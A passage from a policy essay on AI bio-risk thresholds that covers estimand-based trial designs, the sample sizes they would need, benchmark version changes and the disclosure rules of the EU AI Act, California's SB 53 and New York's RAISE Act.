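These rules address the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. A developer could report a tiny trial or an irrelevant benchmark in thorough detail. That would help readers see the problem, but somebody would still have to run a better test.

A more direct remedy is to write the threshold itself as an estimand. A version of CB-1 might read:

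*The developer applies the stronger protections unless a trial shows, with 95% confidence, that twelve weeks' access to the model without safeguards adds less than 5 percentage points to the share of science graduates who complete an agreed set of harmless laboratory tasks, compared with the internet and the AI models of 2023.*

This condition specifies the people, the treatment, the comparison, the outcome and the period, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer, but testing it would be expensive. If the model added nothing and 6.6% of people succeeded anyway, as in the Active Site control group, the trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of meeting the condition, compared with about 76 in each group in Active Site's trial. The models of 2023 may no longer be available, and success at the harmless tasks might not reflect the ability to cause harm.

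Precise thresholds have another drawback. A developer could prepare its model for the agreed tasks, or follow the wording while a different danger grew. A sensible policy would combine a numerical threshold with a duty to act on other serious evidence. The threshold would make a bad result harder for the developer to explain away, and the duty would cover dangers that nobody had thought to measure.

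Repeated trials could also show which benchmarks predict how much a model helps people, but only if the benchmarks stay the same. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to support newer models' settings, Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and it is probably right. But a rule that predicted laboratory success from such scores would make different predictions depending on the version, so researchers would have to run both versions on the same models before replacing one with the other.

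Some benchmarks may not be worth calibrating. Anthropic plans to drop a test of designing DNA that evades suppliers' checks, because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work biologically. Dropping a poor measure is better than keeping it to preserve an unbroken record, as long as the developer explains what will replace it.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists human uplift studies as a possible method. Neither text requires a randomised trial for every model or specifies how large an effect is too large.

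California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both the Californian and the European rules.

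The Californian law is unusually clear about the comparator. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the type of model behind chatbots. A developer could therefore argue that an answer adds no catastrophic risk by pointing to a textbook or an ordinary website, but not to a rival's chatbot. This is closer to an internet-only comparison than to the marginal effect of one more release. The exclusion covers only the information in a model's answers, though, and a model can also help by finding a user's mistakes or doing the work itself.

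New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach and adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Faster reports should improve the record of actual harm, but they can't show how much of that harm would have happened without the model. All three laws give developers considerable freedom over what they measure, so two companies can both comply and still publish results that aren't comparable.
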